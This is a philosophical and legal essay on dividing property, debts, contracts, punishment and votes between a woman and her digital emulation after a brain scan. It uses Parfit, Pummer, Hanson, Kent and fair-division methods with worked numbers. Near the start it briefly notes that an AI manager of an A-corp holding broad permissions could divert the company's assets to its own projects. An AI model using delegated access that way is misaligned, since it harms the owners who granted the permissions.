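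Voting rules won't stop someone from logging in and transferring the savings. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a safeguard for AI agents that copy, split and merge. They would create a type of company, the *A-corp*, that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but an action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's secure digital certificate. The AI manager holding the certificate could give other systems narrower permissions.

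This would suit Ruth's household, since a bank that can't tell the two women apart could check a certificate instead. Each woman might be allowed to spend $2,000 a month, while larger payments and any new loan would need approval from both. The emulation could then have put $2,000 into the restaurant on her own, but not $50,000.

Somebody still has to hold the main certificate. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a manager with broad permissions could take the company's assets for its own projects. They expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money and disappear. That may be good enough for an economy with many thousands of companies, but Ruth has only one house. She would need a rule requiring both women's consent for any change to the permissions, and a judge who could act if one of them got around it.

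These safeguards treat the women as two people, each of whom has her own permissions, can refuse consent and can take the other to court. A copyhood can include these safeguards because its members remain separate individuals who jointly own a company. They are incompatible with the dividual, and with Rothblatt's shared identity if the law applies it to everything. Under the version that protects both women best, they are therefore one person only to outsiders such as the bank, while their relationship with each other is close to the collective that Sandberg had suggested for equal successors.

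The original could get more protection by putting the emulation in its own company. Sudia recommends this for artificial minds, with a bank account, lines of credit and liability insurance in the company's name. A bank where he had worked did something similar with a new digital certificate business, because its managers feared enormous claims if the cryptography failed. With a separate company, the emulation's creditors couldn't normally reach the house, but the emulation would also give up its claim to be the same legal person as the woman who lives there. A cautious lender would probably ask the original for a personal guarantee, and if she signed one, she would be liable for the restaurant after all.

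## The view that an agreement before the scan should decide

Ruth could settle much of this herself before the scan. She could sign a document that gives the house to whoever wakes up at home and the savings to the emulation. She could also put everything into a jointly owned company, or leave the emulation nothing. On Tuesday a judge would have to read the document but wouldn't have to decide which woman is Ruth. Nobody would need a trial like the one Cushing imagines in *You & Yours* (2020), where competing theories of personal identity are argued in a court battle over an inheritance.

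The document could take effect whichever theory is right. If the original alone is Ruth, she has given some of her own property to a new person. If both women are Ruth, or if two women shared her body all along, both of them signed the contract. If Ruth ceased to exist when she divided, as Parfit thinks he would in My Division, she has left something very like a will. If the document gives the emulation $300,000, the emulation gets that sum in every case, although a lawyer would treat a gift, a contract and a will differently.

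One proposal, from an online discussion of copied minds, has three rules. Anyone who arranges to be copied should specify beforehand who gets which assets. Those assets include her vote and welfare benefits, so copying doesn't create extra votes or benefits. If she specified nothing and nobody can tell which claimant is the original, the two should agree on a solution, such as an even split or a coin toss, since they have the same values and information. Ruth's claimants can't rely on the third rule, because everyone can tell the woman at home from the program on the server, and this difference gives each of them her own arguments to make.

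### Forking clauses

Ruth's document can dispose of what she owns, but many of her entitlements are contractual, and the other party has a say in those. In *Contract and identity law updated for forks*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction role-playing game Eclipse Phase, DataPacRat asked how the law could cope with *forks*, the game's word for copies of a person. Sandberg, posting as Arenamontanus, replied by describing a society in which everything is based on contracts.

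A contract there can bind both forks by treating each as the person who signed it. More often it has a forking clause. Sandberg's example is a contract with a security firm for personal protection. One fork, the "prime", keeps the contract, and the other has a right to open an identical one. Each then has protection and pays the monthly fee. The fine print determines whether the customer, the firm, a third party or a random draw picks the prime.

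This would suit Ruth's email provider, which gains a second customer on terms it already accepts. It works less well if the contract is a bargain for Ruth. Suppose she pays 3 percent on her $100,000 loan and banks now charge 7. An identical loan would save the emulation about $4,000 a year at the lender's expense. A lender would probably write a clause that leaves the loan with whichever of the two keeps the house and gives the other no right to a new loan.

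In Sandberg's society, people sign a separate document before forking that states which fork gets which possessions. They may choose an even split, something more complicated, or a jointly owned company, and anyone who forks without such a statement risks lawsuits. A few old contracts there, like almost all real contracts signed so far, were written before people thought about forking. By his account, people have either exploited the loopholes in these contracts for all they could get, or left the loopholes alone and improvised to preserve a good working relationship.

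### Hanson's copies and their jobs

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considers the terms on which someone might agree to be copied. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and hears from somebody willing to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he supposes that she keeps everything unique, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts from scratch. She might still agree if she expected the copy's wages to give it a life worth living. The copy could even start with a loan to pay off for its own brain and body. Hanson leaves it to her whether to give the copy any of her wealth.

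The copy is protected by Ruth's unwillingness to create it on terms that would make its life not worth having, but she could easily get those terms wrong. Suppose the emulation starts with a $90,000 loan, earns $6,000 a month and pays $1,500 a month for its computer. It could repay the loan in twenty months, ignoring interest. But in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulations, or *ems*, Hanson (2016) expects copying to push almost all wages down to no more than about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. If the emulation could earn only $1,800 a month, it would have $300 left over and would need twenty-five years to repay the loan.

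Hanson doesn't settle who should own what after a copy is made. He says many legal regimes could govern how ems are made, and for most of the book he doesn't choose between them, since his forecasts mainly require that ems fill jobs worth more than their hardware costs. He thinks ems who can veto copies of themselves will feel more strongly that they own their existence. He also expects the *clan*, meaning all the copies of one human, to become a unit of finance and liability, because ems will trust their clans more than we trust our families.

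He does describe how an em would agree to being copied. She can ask beforehand what job, location and friends the new copy would have. She should be willing to take on any of the resulting roles, because she finds out which one is hers only after the copying. Typically one copy continues in the old role and the others start new ones.

An em and its copy run on the same kind of hardware, so either can take either role, but no clinic can give Ruth's emulation the role of the woman with the body. Hanson expects the first scans to be destructive, and a reviewer on Econlib (2016) complained that he writes "vanishingly little" about the lives of biological humans. His book is therefore a better guide to what two emulations might agree to than to what the original Ruth owes her emulation.

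### Not knowing which one she will be

Still, an em who might end up in any of the roles has a selfish reason to make all of them bearable. Ruth would have the same reason if she thought she might wake up as either woman. The philosopher John Rawls applied a similar idea to whole societies when he asked what principles people would choose if they didn't know what their place would be.

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument can deliver. Let *p* be Ruth's chance of waking up as the original, and let *x* be the original's share of the $600,000. Suppose each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her, which economists represent with a logarithm. She should then choose *x* to make this as large as possible:

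*p* × log(*x*) + (1 − *p*) × log(600,000 − *x*)

Her best choice is the split at which moving one more dollar from one woman to the other would gain her nothing. That happens when *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(600,000 − *x*), so *x* = 600,000 × *p*. If she thinks her chances of waking up at home are even, each woman gets $300,000. If she is 90 percent sure of waking up at home, she leaves the emulation $60,000.

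The even split depends on her disliking risk. If every dollar were worth the same to her however many she had, an even chance would give her no reason to prefer an equal split to leaving everything to one of them, because she would get $300,000 on average either way.

Ruth could also treat *p* as the share of her concern that she gives to the original, rather than as a probability. Talk of chances may seem odd when she knows that one woman will wake up at home and another on a server, and Wiley would say that the question of which one she will be is badly formed. If Parfit is right that she has about as much reason to care about either, *p* is still about a half.

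The argument fails for someone who is certain that she will wake up only as the original. The essay *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* takes this view. It grants that a perfect copy would be conscious, but holds that the original consciousness carries on with its own experience and ends if its brain is destroyed, whether or not a copy exists. For someone who believes this, *p* is 1, and self-interest gives her no reason to leave the emulation anything. She might still leave it something, but she would regard that as generosity to someone else.

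Suppose Ruth holds this view and signs an agreement that leaves everything to the original. The emulation wakes up with the same conviction, expecting to be the original, and finds out that it is the copy. It will probably start to think that equal shares are fair. The original will attribute this change to self-interest, and the emulation can answer that the original's opinion serves her own interests just as much.

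A clinic could create the uncertainty that Ruth lacked on Monday. After the scan, it could show both women the same simulated room, with the original wearing a headset, and ask each how to divide the estate before telling her which one she is. Her old certainty would not help her tell, because the emulation would be equally certain. The two would probably give much the same answer, since they would have the same memories and seem to be in the same room. If both answered "everything to the original", each would have taken an even chance of giving away her own half.

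But the original could reasonably refuse to take part. If she owned the house on Monday and hasn't given it away, she still owns it while a headset stops her from knowing who she is, just as she would if she had amnesia. Uncertainty gives Ruth a prudent reason to sign a fair agreement, but it gives the emulation a claim against an unwilling original only if we already think both women's interests should count equally.

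### A signature the emulation remembers

If the emulation isn't Ruth, it never signed the agreement, even though it remembers doing so. A contract normally binds only the people who made it, so the agreement would bind the emulation only if the law had already decided that the emulation was Ruth, and the agreement was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

The objection has little force when applied to property. Ruth doesn't need the emulation's consent to keep her own house, just as an aunt doesn't need her nephew's consent to leave him out of her will. As Bechtold, Dari Mattiacci and colleagues explain in *Property Without Law*, the holder of a property right can enforce it against people who later acquire other rights in the same thing, whether or not they agreed to it. The emulation also can't easily avoid the agreement by claiming that the house was partly its own, because it would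 have to argue that it is Ruth, or one of two women who were there from the start, and in either case it signed the agreement.

Bechtold and colleagues add that people can't invent new kinds of property right by agreement, because only a legislature can. So Ruth could leave the house to one woman or to both jointly, but she couldn't bind a later buyer to an arrangement in which the house changes owner every time somebody makes another copy.

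The emulation's share needs more care, because in common-law countries a mere promise to give somebody money is usually unenforceable. If the document only promises the emulation $300,000, and only the original is Ruth, she could later refuse to pay. Ruth would do better to transfer the money before the scan to a trustee, who would hold it for the emulation as trustees already hold property for children not yet born. That would work only if the law let an emulation be a beneficiary.

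A missing signature matters much more when the document imposes burdens. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the television series *Upload*, in which people accept a company's terms of service, including the loss of their legal personhood, before they upload. They argue that California law would uphold such terms, because it enforces even an oppressive standard-form contract unless the results are also overly harsh or one-sided. The courts in the series wouldn't recognise any harshness, since they don't treat uploads as persons.

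If Ruth's agreement could do that, she could sell thirty years of the emulation's labour in exchange for a discount on the scan. The reason for letting her decide was that she owned what she was allocating, and she doesn't own what another person will earn. A court could enforce her division of the house and savings but strike out the clause about the thirty years of labour. Parents can't sign away a child's right to support, and if we accept the comparison with parents, the court could also order the original to support a penniless emulation for a while, whatever the agreement says.

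In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), the fictional LoadBear sets terms that an emulation might willingly keep. LoadBear is dead, but his emulations let anyone download and run his mind on certain conditions. Whoever starts a copy must not torture it and must let it contact at least one of several outside bodies. The copy may owe money for its creation, but it must either have a reasonable chance of paying off the debt or be free. A new copy has two reasons to keep the terms. Whoever runs it could slow it down or delete it, and every LoadBear has a better chance of surviving if LoadBears are known for keeping their word.

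Ruth's emulation has much less reason to protect a family reputation, because it is the only copy. If the document leaves it nothing, it has little to lose by going to court. Ruth could give it a reason to accept the division by leaving it $300,000 that it would lose if it sued for more. Lawyers already put clauses like this in wills.

### If Ruth signed nothing

Many people die without a will, and some would surely be scanned without an agreement. DataPacRat suggests that the law should then treat the original and the emulation as if they had made a standard contract, modelled on marriage. Everything the scanned person owned would become joint property, and the contract would include terms for dissolving the partnership and giving each a separate bank account. This default contract resembles a copyhood, except that Ruth could have replaced it with her own terms.

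Nobody consented to a default rule, so a legislature has to defend it on grounds other than consent. The rules for people who die without a will have varied widely, for example in what they gave daughters, widows and adopted children. Legislators who accepted animalism would presumably let the original keep everything.

Even legislators who are unsure have a practical reason to make half each the default. If the default left the emulation nothing, a woman who expected to wake up as the original would have no selfish reason to write anything down. If the default were half each and she disliked it, she would have to state her terms before the scan, and the clinic could refuse to go ahead if they were appalling.

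Divorce courts routinely divide households. California generally gives each spouse half of what the couple acquired during the marriage, while judges in most American states divide property equitably. Suppose a court orders an even split of Ruth's estate at market value, and the original wants to stay in the house.

The lender asks for its $100,000, which comes out of the savings and leaves $200,000 in cash. The original owes the emulation $300,000 for its half, so she gives it the $200,000 and another $100,000 that she borrows against the house. She then has a $400,000 house and a $100,000 debt, so she too has $300,000. If the lender had let the old loan stand, she could have kept it and given the emulation all the savings, and each would still have had $300,000 on paper.

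It isn't quite the same for her in practice. If the old loan cost 3 percent and the new one costs 7, she pays about $4,000 more interest in the first year, and a split at market value leaves this out. A careful court would make the emulation pay half of the extra interest. She also needs a salary that a bank will lend against. If no bank will lend to her, the emulation could wait for the last $100,000 and charge interest, or they could sell the house.

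### One cuts, the other chooses

Market prices also don't reflect how much each woman wants the house. Suppose the lender has been repaid, and the house and $200,000 in cash remain. The original values the house at $460,000 because it is her home. The emulation has no use for living space, so she values the house at its market price of $400,000.

Under *divide and choose*, one woman makes up two lots and the other takes whichever she prefers. One lot could be the house with a duty to pay a certain sum, and the other could be the cash plus that sum. If the original divides, she can protect herself by making the lots equally valuable to her. A payment of $130,000 makes each lot worth $330,000 to her. The emulation values the house lot at only $270,000, so it takes the cash lot.

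If the emulation divides in the same cautious way, it sets the payment at $100,000, which makes each lot worth $300,000 to it. The original takes the house, which is worth $360,000 to her after the payment. Whoever divides, both get at least half by their own valuations, but the one who chooses does better.

This advantage depends on the divider not knowing what the chooser wants. Ruth's claimants know each other far better than most divorcing couples do. The original can work out how much the emulation values the house by asking how much she would value it if she didn't need to sleep. She could then set the payment at $101,000. The emulation would choose $301,000 in cash over a house lot that it values at $299,000, and the original would keep nearly all of the gain. If the emulation were the divider, it could do the same by setting the payment at $129,000.

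| Who divides | Emulation's cash if the divider is cautious | Emulation's cash if the divider guesses the other's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The original | $330,000 | $301,000 |
| The emulation | $300,000 | $329,000 |

They could toss a coin to decide who divides. The emulation would then get $315,000 on average, whether both women are cautious or both are shrewd.

### Sealed bids for a violin

Suppose Ruth also has her grandmother's violin. The grandmother's will forbids selling it outside the family, so it has no market price and isn't part of the $600,000. The original still plays the violin, while the emulation remembers learning on it but can no longer play it.

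The Polish mathematician Bronisław Knaster devised a procedure for objects like this. Each woman writes down in secret what the violin is worth to her, and the higher bidder gets it.

1. The original bids $40,000 and the emulation bids $20,000. Each is entitled to half of what she thinks the violin is worth, so $20,000 for the original and $10,000 for the emulation.
2. The original takes the violin. By her own valuation she has $20,000 too much, and she pays that into a pot.
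3. The emulation takes its $10,000 out of the pot, which leaves $10,000.
4. They split what is left, $5,000 each.

The original has paid $15,000 overall for something she values at $40,000, and the emulation has received $15,000 instead of the $10,000 it thought it was due. Each is $5,000 better off than they had a right to expect. With two bidders, the payment is always a quarter of the sum of the two bids.

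The same method works for the house. If the original bids $460,000 and the emulation bids $400,000, the original gets the house and pays the emulation $215,000. With half of the $200,000 in cash, the emulation ends up with $315,000, which is what it would get on average from the coin toss, but without depending on chance.

People with the same memories can guess each other's secret bids more easily. If the original guesses that the emulation will bid $20,000, she can bid $21,000 and pay only $10,250. If the emulation guesses that the original will bid $40,000, it can bid $39,000 and collect $19,750. If both try this, the emulation wins a violin it can't play and pays $15,000 for it, which leaves it only $5,000 better off by its own valuation. The original gets $15,000 instead of the violin, which she would have kept for the same sum if both had bid honestly. Each can foresee the other's temptation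 as well as her own, which may be the best reason for them to bid honestly.

### Old debts and old jobs

The lender isn't a party to the women's agreement about the $100,000 loan. If the law counts both women as the borrower, the lender can pursue either until it releases one of them. DataPacRat makes the same point about compensation for a crime committed before the copying. The victim needs the full amount and has no reason to care which fork pays. Whoever pays more than her share can then recover the difference from the other. Divorce settlements often require the spouse who keeps the house to refinance the loan within a fixed time, to free the other spouse from it. Ruth could put the same requirement in her agreement.

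She should also allow for debts that nobody remembers. If a $30,000 tax bill for last year arrives in March, two women who each took half of the estate should each pay $15,000.

Even a release may not protect the emulation from the effects of the original's behaviour. Hanson thinks lenders might refuse an emulation if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or might lend only to the family as a whole. A lender could then turn the emulation down because the original stopped paying her mortgage. Hanson suggests that if the law held all copies responsible for what any one of them did, families could buy insurance against their members' behaviour.

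Employment is harder to divide than debt. An employer with one vacancy can't sensibly promise an identical contract to every copy of an employee, so Sandberg's rule for the security firm won't work here. A forking clause could leave the job with the original and guarantee the emulation an interview for the next vacancy, since the firm already knows how well the emulation works. If the two would rather share the job, the firm could pay one salary and let them divide the hours, provided it can tell which of them made a mistake.

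Ruth also can't transfer her qualifications by agreement. In LoadBear's imagined 2040, many colleges still don't accept that a copy of someone who passed their tests is as qualified as the person who sat them. The LoadBears got around this by starting fresh copies and having them take various tests immediately, to show employers which ones any new copy could pass. Ruth's emulation could do the same, and a regulator might reasonably let it sit the accountancy examinations in its first week.

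The employer will probably worry more about the promises Ruth made. Suppose she agreed to keep clients' affairs confidential and not to work for a competitor within a year of leaving. The original is still bound. If the emulation is a new person, it has promised nothing, yet it knows the same clients and secrets, so it could open a rival practice on Wednesday. Ruth could prevent this by giving it the $300,000 only if it makes the same promises. That seems fair for confidentiality, but it is much less fair for the ban on competing, because the emulation would be out of work for a year in return for a job that the original has kept.

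### Food and computing time

Half each may also look unfair if one woman has higher living expenses. Suppose the original spends $2,500 a month on food, medicine and upkeep, and the emulation pays its usual $1,500 for a computer. If Ruth wants the $600,000 to last both of them equally long, the original gets $375,000 and the emulation $225,000, which is enough for 150 months each.

Falling computing prices could quickly upset this division. LoadBear puts the cost of renting hardware for one emulation at about $7,000 a year. At that price, the rule would give the original about $486,000 and the emulation about $114,000. The emulation would lose about $111,000 because computers had become cheaper, which is a poor reason to give the original more. The rule also doesn't account for how long each will live.

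The emulation can also reduce the money it needs by running more slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so at half speed Ruth's would cost $750 a month. If its $300,000 earned 3 percent a year after inflation, the $9,000 of interest would pay for that indefinitely. Each year would feel like six months to it, and other people would seem to talk twice as fast. It would still pay $1,500 for each month it experienced, but a judge who counted only calendar months would think it had become cheap to run.

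The original has no such option, and an illness could use up her half in a year. Ruth could allow for this before the scan by paying for certain needs out of the whole estate. If she set aside $60,000 towards the original's health insurance and $36,000 for the emulation's first two years of computing, $504,000 would remain, and each woman could have $252,000 to spend as she liked.

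## Whether claims need identity and whether copying multiplies them

An agreement can give the emulation $252,000 without anyone having to decide whether it is Ruth. If she signed nothing, the emulation's claim must rest on what she did before the scan, such as buying the house and earning the savings. It then matters whether one person can hold a claim that another acquired. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". If the emulation does have a claim, that claim may add to what other people owed Ruth or only take a share of it.

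### Backup's protest

Parfit, in *A Response* (1987), returns to the Branch-Line Case, in which a traveller and his replica are alive at the same time. He supposes that the traveller, Parfit himself, had committed a serious crime. The replica, whom he calls Backup, tries to escape but ends up in court. The judge admits that Backup isn't Parfit. But Backup seems to remember Parfit's life and is like him in every other way, and the judge thinks this is enough to make Backup guilty and deserving of a life sentence. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit or to have these memories, and that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before Backup existed.

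Parfit expects most people to side with Backup, and he asks why. On his *reductionist* view, being the same person just consists in certain physical and psychological connections. Backup has the psychological ones and lacks only their normal cause, the continued existence of Parfit's brain. People would say that Backup is innocent because he isn't Parfit, and hardly anyone would say it is because his memories came through a scanner. They treat not being Parfit as a further and more important fact, but Parfit thinks there is no such fact. He concludes that if only such a fact could make a person guilty, then nobody ever deserves to be punished for anything.

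Now suppose that Parfit also had savings, and Backup asks for them. If Backup's defense to the crime is that he didn't exist before the replication, he can't consistently claim that he earned Parfit's money.

But the protest wouldn't rule out every claim Backup might have to the money, because money can pass from one person to another and guilt can't. A son can inherit his father's savings, but no court would make him serve the rest of his father's sentence. So Backup can plead innocent and still take the savings if Parfit leaves them to him, or if the law makes a replica its original's heir. He would then receive only what was left after Parfit's debts, and he couldn't complain if Parfit had preferred his children. Such an inheritance would be worth something in the Branch-Line Case, where the traveller has only days to live. Ruth's original is healthy, so the emulation would need a gift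 from her or a law that divides her estate while she is alive.

Parfit's conclusion about punishment also undermines only some arguments for owning property. If nobody deserves anything for past acts, the original doesn't deserve the house for having worked weekends. But few people think ownership depends on desert. A lottery winner owns her prize because of the rules of the lottery. The original could appeal to a rule that title stays with the living body until someone transfers it, instead of arguing that she earned the house, though such a rule would still need some justification.

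Some people who sympathise with Backup may feel differently about a case in *Does Division Multiply Desert?* (Pummer 2014). Theron Pummer imagines that he has murdered an old lady and has since sincerely repented. After a drunk driver wrecks his body, surgeons put the two halves of his brain into two cloned bodies, producing two men, Lefty and Righty. By the argument from transitivity, they can't both be the killer. But Lefty would have been the killer if Righty's half had been lost. Pummer finds it hard to believe that Lefty could get away with murder on what he calls a technicality in the logic of identity. He calls both men the killer's *continuers*, and thinks that being a continuer might be enough to deserve the punishment.

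The cases differ in practice because if Lefty and Righty both go free, nobody is held responsible for the murder, whereas a court that acquits Backup can still convict the traveller. Ruth's original can also still be held responsible for the fraud. Pummer's reasoning applies to the emulation only if the emulation would have been Ruth had the scan killed her, which an animalist denies.

The cause of a memory matters too. Pummer imagines a machine that gives an innocent woman, Barbara, the memories and attitudes of a murderer. He thinks she still deserves no punishment, because her memory of the murder doesn't come from having committed it. Ruth's emulation remembers the fraud because Ruth committed it, although the memory came through a scanner and a file. Barbara also had a life of her own before the machine altered her, while the emulation has no past except Ruth's. The emulation therefore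 seems closer to Lefty than to Barbara.

### Ten years of torture or nine and a half

Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, starts from the everyday principle that only the person who did something merits punishment or reward for it. He argues that if Parfit were right about identity, this principle would be useless in a society where people often divided. Criminals could escape punishment by dividing, since neither successor would be the person who committed the crime. People would also do little for rewards that only the doer could collect, because they might well divide first. But on the multiple occupancy view, two people shared the body all along, so both did the deed and the principle can stay.

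According to Noonan, Jacob Ross argues in *Divided we fall* (2014) that fission forces us to give up some basic ethical intuition whatever theory of identity we hold, including Parfit's. One of his arguments is about a man called Clive, who has known nothing but torture and has to choose between two operations.

- **Replacement:** surgeons keep one half of Clive's brain, chosen by a coin toss, and replace the other half with a duplicate. The man who wakes up suffers ten more years of torture.
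- **Division:** surgeons separate the halves and complete each with a duplicate, so two men wake up. One suffers ten more years and the other nine, and a coin toss decides which.

Division looks worse than replacement, since it adds a second man and nine more years of torture. But suppose that Clive would survive division as one of the two men, and that he cares about his own future. He would then have an even chance of ten or nine years of torture, an average of 9.5, while replacement would certainly give him ten. So he has a selfish reason to choose division, even though nobody should want it. Ross thinks the multiple occupancy view has this result too, because each of the people sharing Clive's body could expect 9.5 years.

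Noonan replies that this calculation depends on a question nobody can ask before the operation. Like Lewis, he holds that people who share a body can't yet think about themselves separately. Both people know for certain that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine, but neither can ask which of the two he will be, so neither can expect an average of 9.5 years of suffering.

Ross also argues from what would have happened without the division. Suppose Clive divides, and the man with the left half of the brain gets nine years of torture. If the surgeons had kept only the right half, there would have been one survivor, with ten years of torture. Ross thinks it absurd to count the left-half man's nine years in the division's favour, since all the division added was those nine years of torture. Noonan answers that the man would have been that single survivor, and that once the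 operation is over he can think about himself. He then has good reason to prefer nine years to ten, even if God might see no improvement.

These replies seem to defend the multiple occupancy view against Ross, but anyone who accepts them has to give up the argument that Ruth should provide for both women because she has an even chance of being either.

### Twenty years each

If both claimants can inherit what Ruth deserved or was owed, it might seem that copying doubles it. Pummer's main argument is about punishment, and it starts from three beliefs that are each hard to deny. People who do something very wrong deserve punishment even if they have repented and punishing them would help nobody. Division by itself can't increase the total punishment that people deserve. And how much a person deserves can't depend on whether somebody else merely exists. If the murder deserves twenty years, the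 three beliefs lead to a contradiction:

1. Before the accident, the killer deserves twenty years.
2. If only the left half of his brain had survived, Lefty would have deserved twenty years.
3. In fact both halves survive, but Righty's existence can't change what Lefty deserves. So Lefty still deserves twenty years.
4. If only the right half had survived, Righty would have deserved twenty years.
5. Lefty's existence can't change what Righty deserves either. So Righty also deserves twenty years.
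6. Between them, Lefty and Righty therefore deserve forty years.
7. So division has increased the total, which we assumed it couldn't do.

One could accept that division multiplies desert. Forty years for one murder may not sound absurd, and Sandberg's 1997 proposal would have punished every copy in full. But Pummer then imagines a machine that regrows each half into a whole brain, after which Lefty and Righty each have the same accident, and the process repeats. After ten divisions there are 1,024 people, all sorry about the same murder, who would together deserve 20,480 years, even though nobody has done anything wrong since the first day. Someone could reply that more punishment requires more wrongdoing only where people don't divide, and Pummer thinks that reply is defensible.

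Pummer's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose that Angela deserves twenty years for a planned murder and Barbara deserves fifteen for an impulsive one, and that they then merge into one person, Carol. Punishing Carol amounts to punishing both of them, so a fair sentence is presumably somewhere in between. A simple average would be 17.5 years. Now suppose instead that Angela divides into a million people a few seconds before the merger, and they all merge with Barbara to form Dorothy. If each of the million deserves twenty years, the average is almost exactly twenty. Dorothy should then serve about two and a half years longer than Carol because of a division that lasted a few seconds. If Barbara had divided instead, the average would be about fifteen. Software might be easier to merge than people, so a court for emulations would have to deal with this problem.

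The alternative is what Pummer calls *Divided Desert*. Lefty and Righty would deserve ten years each, and after ten divisions each of the 1,024 people would deserve about a week. But then the punishment Lefty deserves depends on whether Righty happens to survive. Luck can affect how much a murderer suffers, since he might find a good hiding place, but it doesn't seem able to affect how much he deserves to suffer. This is probably why one year each for Ruth's fraud looks too lenient. Pummer concludes that we have some reason to doubt that people ever deserve to suffer when it would do no good.

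### The same argument about money

Pummer's argument is about punishment, and the following adaptation to money is not his. Suppose that Ruth's brother borrowed $100,000 from her some years ago, and that her $600,000 doesn't include this loan.

1. On Monday morning, the brother owes Ruth $100,000.
2. If the scan had killed her, he would have owed the emulation $100,000.
3. If the emulation had never run, he would have owed the original $100,000.
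4. What he owes one woman can't depend on whether the other exists.
5. So he owes each of them $100,000, or $200,000 in all.

The conclusion must be wrong. The brother borrowed $100,000, promised to repay that much, and had nothing to do with the scan, yet he would owe $102.4 million if Ruth's scan led to 1,024 claimants. An animalist can reject step 2, but anyone who accepts step 2 needs to reject step 4.

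The number of successors can more easily reduce debts and claims than deserved punishment. In a note, Pummer considers a debtor who divides, and suggests that each successor might owe only a fraction of the debt. Luck often reduces what people owe, for instance when a creditor forgives a loan or a stranger pays it off, so the number of one's fellow successors might reduce it too. Luck can also reduce what people are due. A girl who expects to inherit her parents' whole estate may get half of it if they have a second child, and nobody thinks that the estate has to double to compensate her.

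So the brother owes $100,000 once. He has paid in full whether the women take $50,000 each or one collects it all for both. With 1,024 claimants, each share would be $97.66. This limits the comparison between Ruth's claimants and a bankrupt's creditors, because creditors who get fifty cents on the dollar receive less than they were promised, while the brother pays everything he owes. Each woman may have a full claim relative to the other, but that doesn't give them two full claims against somebody else. The same limit applies to most people's savings, since money in a bank account is legally a debt that the bank owes its customer.

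Full ownership of a house can't double either, for a simpler reason. It includes the right to keep everyone else out, so if both women had it over the same house, each would be entitled to lock the other out. Co-owners can both use every room, but only because neither may exclude the other, so each has a weaker right than Ruth had on Monday.

### A pie and a hundred people

The emulation's best argument for owning half the house was the multiple occupancy view, on which both women bought it. But if two women were there before the scan, we may have to count both when dividing other things. Rachael Briggs and Daniel Nolan test this with an example about a cherry pie in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*.

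Six people want to share a pie cut into six equal slices. Each person's first slice gives them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so two slices give 48 units, three give 56, and the whole pie gives 63. The six want as much total enjoyment as possible, so they plan to have one slice each.

Then one of them mentions that doctors are going to divide him into a hundred people next week. On the multiple occupancy view, a hundred people already share his body, and every one of them will taste whatever he eats. If the other five give up their slices, they lose 5 × 32 = 160 units in total. Each of the hundred gains 31 units, which makes 3,100. So he should get the whole pie. Aiming for the highest average leads to the same result, because the average rises from 32 units to 60. It doesn't matter that he will have digested the pie before the operation,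 because on this view a hundred people will already have enjoyed it.

This absurd result depends not only on the multiple occupancy view but also on the assumption that we should maximise happiness by adding up the happiness of each person. Lewis would say that only six people are at the table, because he counts people who share their present stage as one. Briggs and Nolan reply that counting at a single moment isn't enough for someone who wants to make the world better across all times. They think it more promising to add up the happiness of person-stages, so that a shared stage counts once. One difficulty is that a life that goes from misery to contentment may be better than the same life in reverse, even though the stages contain equal amounts of happiness.

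Someone deciding about property can probably use Lewis's method, because people earn wages and cast votes at particular times. Suppose Ruth books her scan for March. On the multiple occupancy view, two women do the firm's accounts in February, but the firm gets one accountant's work and owes one salary. Her booking also wouldn't entitle her to two ballots in a February election. A defender of the view should therefore say that the women hold one share between them until the scan. The emulation is still a co-owner of the house, but Ruth's future division doesn't entitle her to a larger share at other people's expense.

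### Running the same life again

Copying might still multiply benefits to the people copied, even if it doesn't multiply debts. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent imagines several terminally ill twenty-one-year-olds, including Alice and Bob, whose brains we have just enough time to scan. Each could live out a good life in a sealed simulation. We could run a different life for each person, or run Alice's life repeatedly and identically. Copying a file would probably take far fewer resources than scanning another brain, so if every run is equally valuable, we should scan Alice and not Bob.

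Kent finds this hard to accept and distinguishes two possible reasons for rejecting it. *Replication inferiority* is the view that repeating Alice's life is worth less than running different lives. *Replication futility* is the stronger view that repeating it is worth nothing, because her life is already part of the universe and she gains nothing from having it again. He also thinks it may be unjust to give Alice many lives when other people could have had one each.

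Parfit's position is unclear. He compared division to a drug that doubles a man's remaining years, yet he judged it only about as good as ordinary survival. Kent infers that Parfit gave little weight to the extra years, and is surprised that he never explained why.

By contrast, Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that running a program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once. The two positions are compatible, because Kent allows that a repeated life might contain new experiences and still add no value. But they would probably lead to different policies on spare copies.

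Suppose the clinic runs Ruth's emulation on two servers in perfect step, in case one fails. Few people would give it two votes. Kent points out that it's hard even to say when a program is running twice, since one could regard each wire in a computer as several thinner wires carrying the same signal. If the government paid a benefit for every running copy, people could earn more by adding redundant hardware. A small glitch in one server shouldn't make the emulation count twice either. Kent argues that if an exact repeat adds no value, a repeat in which one shade of red looks slightly different can't add much.

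None of this counts against the emulation having its own claim. The emulation and the original stop being near-duplicates quite soon, because one lives on a server and the other with a family. Kent's doubts apply to backups and to copies kept from living different lives.

Briggs and Nolan give another reason not to reward sheer numbers. A patient has a week to live, and her hospital has a machine that divides people but leaves them in chronic pain. Each successor's life is worth slightly more than half the life she would otherwise have had. The total value therefore rises with every division, and someone who cared only about the total would keep dividing her until the successors' lives were barely worth living. Yet each successor would be worse off than she would have been without division.

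### One vote, shared or doubled

Ruth's brother could say that he never borrowed more than $100,000. A government can't give that answer about voting, because it promised a vote to every adult citizen, and Ruth did nothing to earn hers. If the emulation is a person and a citizen, it seems to have as good a claim to a ballot as anybody else, so copying multiplies claims to vote unless someone changes the rules.

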